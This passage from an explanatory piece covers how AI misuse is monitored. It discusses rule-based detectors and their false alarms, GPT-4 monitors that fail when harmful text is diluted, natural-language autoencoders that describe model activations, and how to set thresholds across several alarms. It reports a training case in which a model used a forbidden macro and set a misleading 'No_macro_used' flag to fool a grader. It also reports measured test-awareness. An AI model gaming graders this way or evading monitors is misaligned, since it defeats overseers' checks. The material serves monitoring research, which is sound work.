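The team tested the rules on nine kinds of misuse, using conversations written by GPT-4.1 and harmless ones on closely related subjects. With Mistral-7B as the monitored model, the false-positive rate was at most 2% for every kind of misuse. A classifier trained on the same nine kinds without the smaller elements averaged 7% and reached 35% for phishing. Running the detector slowed the model by less than 1%.

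The rules did much worse on some ordinary conversations. They flagged 8.8% of those from UltraChat, a public collection, and 0.8% of those from another. At the 8.8% rate, a service would get 88,000 false alarms per million harmless exchanges.

The rules suggest some likely causes. The one for election propaganda requires only "create content" and "electoral politics", so a request for help with a school essay about an election could satisfy it. In the team's experiments, an element also usually counted as present if it appeared anywhere in the conversation. Someone who asked about a tax return and later wanted a threatening scene for a thriller could trigger the tax-scam rule. Such coincidences are more common in long conversations. If two unrelated elements each appear in 30% of long conversations, both appear in 9%.

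Rozenfeld and colleagues also compared their rules with GPT-4 reading the text. GPT-4 did as well as the rules on plain misuse. When the team diluted the harmful content with harmless chatter, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% for conversations that fed delusions and 15% for election propaganda, while the rules still caught more than 85% in every category. But the team designed these attacks to fool text monitors, and left attacks that avoid triggering the elements for future work. GPT-4 is also far weaker than the models available now.

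### Descriptions instead of numbers

The 491 example came from a natural-language autoencoder, a method that uses no fixed categories. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic start with two copies of the monitored model. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Anthropic explains that nobody can check a description directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The trained systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

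Such descriptions can reveal something no one thought to build a probe for. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used", set to true. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned.

The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text. One named a Korean historical source that did not appear in the passage. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur across several tokens are more likely to be true. Unlike a linear probe, the describing model can add information that the activation does not contain.

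Turning the descriptions into a score reintroduces some familiar problems. To measure how often Opus 4.6 seemed to recognise a test, the team checked the descriptions for 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any of them mentioned an evaluation. The rate was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned its suspicion in writing. But on a test about blackmail, the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the sampled tokens missed the relevant passage. The team warns that a measured rate of 20% does not mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

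The method takes too much compute to use on all traffic. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 1,000-token answer would take about 500,000. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Instead of describing every token, an operator could use a probe to raise the alarm and then describe only the few highest-scoring tokens.

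It isn't clear how much the descriptions add to careful reading. The team acknowledges that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their tests of how informative the descriptions were. Better evidence that the descriptions add something comes from an exercise in which AI agents investigated a model with a hidden objective. Agents with access to the descriptions could identify the root cause without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed.

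### The price of more gauges

False alarms add up across gauges as they do across repeated checks, so ten independent gauges that each flag 1% of harmless units together flag 9.6%. The operator can keep the total to at most 1%, even if the gauges aren't independent, by setting each one to flag at most 0.1% of harmless units, but the higher thresholds miss more harmful ones.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of a model update, that harmless scores have a mean of 0, harmful scores have a mean of 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one gauge reacts to a particular harm, its detection rate falls as more gauges share the 1%.

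| Gauges sharing a 1% limit | Limit for each gauge | Detection rate of the relevant gauge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 66% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 46% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 39% |

A specialised gauge with a limit of 0.1% needs harmful scores with a mean of about 3.8 instead of 3 to catch 75% of its harm, or an AUROC of 0.996 instead of 0.983. Ten specialised probes can therefore make a worse alarm than one general probe, even if each is slightly better than the general one. But the limits don't have to be equal. An operator who gave half of the 1% to the gauge for the worst harm would catch 66% of that harm, while the other nine gauges would each catch about 40% of theirs.

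Equal limits of 0.1% are stricter than necessary if the gauges tend to flag the same harmless requests. The operator can instead convert all ten scores to a common scale, take the highest, and set one threshold for it on harmless data. Certifying a 1% limit for that combined score takes at least 299 independent harmless units, while certifying ten separate limits of 0.1%, with 95% confidence in all of them at once, takes about 5,300. An alarm is raised when the highest score crosses the threshold, and knowing which gauge produced that score helps the operator decide who should respond.
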